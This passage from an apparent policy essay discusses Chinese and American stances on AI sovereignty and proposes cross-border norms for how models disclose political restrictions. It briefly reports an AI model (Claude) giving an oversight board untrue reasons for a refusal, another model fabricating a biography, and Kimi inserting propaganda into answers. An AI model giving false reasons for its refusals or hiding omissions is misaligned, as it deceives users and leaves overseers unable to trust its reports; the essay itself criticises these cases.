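China supports the UN process but wants it to respect state sovereignty. In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called on AI suppliers to respect other countries' sovereignty and strictly follow their laws. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024) adds respect for the receiving country's economic and social system. At the Geneva meeting, China's ambassador defined digital sovereignty in narrower and more commercial terms, as a country's right to choose AI products without having to take sides (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Ambassador Jia Guide Delivers Remarks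 on “Bridging AI Divides”*, 2026).

China has also founded the World AI Cooperation Organization, headquartered in Shanghai. Its principles include respect for sovereignty and "the diversity of civilizations", according to Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026). Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in July. More followed on 31 July, including Iran and Vietnam, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Participants at a Brookings discussion noted that no Western country had joined and saw the organisation as more about optics than clear commitments.

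The American and Chinese governments disagree about the UN, but neither wants an outside body to judge the political content of its models. A treaty on what values models should express is therefore very unlikely. An agreement on how openly developers apply their restrictions would require less of both governments.

### Norms that different governments could accept

The easiest norm to defend is that a model should not lie about why it refuses a request. Claude broke this norm when it gave the Oversight Board untrue reasons for not criticising a leader. Chinese, American and Swiss rules all call for accuracy in some form, and a false reason for a refusal is inaccurate whatever one thinks of the leader. The same principle would rule out invented facts, such as a Chinese model's made-up biography of Liu Xiaobo. It would not settle whether Crimea is Russian, because the governments disagree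 about the accurate answer.

A norm of disclosing political restrictions would be more demanding. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (2026) draws on research about fair procedure, which holds that automated decisions are legitimate only if people have a voice, receive reasons and can contest the result, and if others can audit the records. A notice that an answer omits information because of a particular law would give people a reason and, at least in countries where contesting a law is safe, something specific to contest.

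A notice could name the category of restriction without repeating the forbidden claim. A censor may still object that this draws attention to the forbidden subject, but China already publishes its list of risk types. OpenAI already promises notices of this kind in ChatGPT.

Chinese regulators would probably have to change how they count refusals, since their tests now favour evasive answers over open ones. If assessors did not count an incomplete answer as a refusal when it included a notice of the omission, companies would have less reason to hide what they left out.

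Governments could also agree that one country's political restrictions should not apply when a model is used in another country. China's own principles support this. If suppliers must respect the sovereignty of the countries they serve, a Chinese model shouldn't insert Communist Party messages into answers about Australia, as Kimi did. American companies would also have to stop applying Thai law to users in Australia. The principle does not protect people from restrictions their own government demands, and it could even require foreign suppliers to help enforce those restrictions.

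Outsiders could check compliance without agreeing on political values. They could ask the same question from two countries, compare the answers and see whether each omission carries a notice. In its position paper, China calls for global standards for assessing the risks of large models. The proposal concerns cybersecurity, but such a standard could include a count of unexplained refusals.
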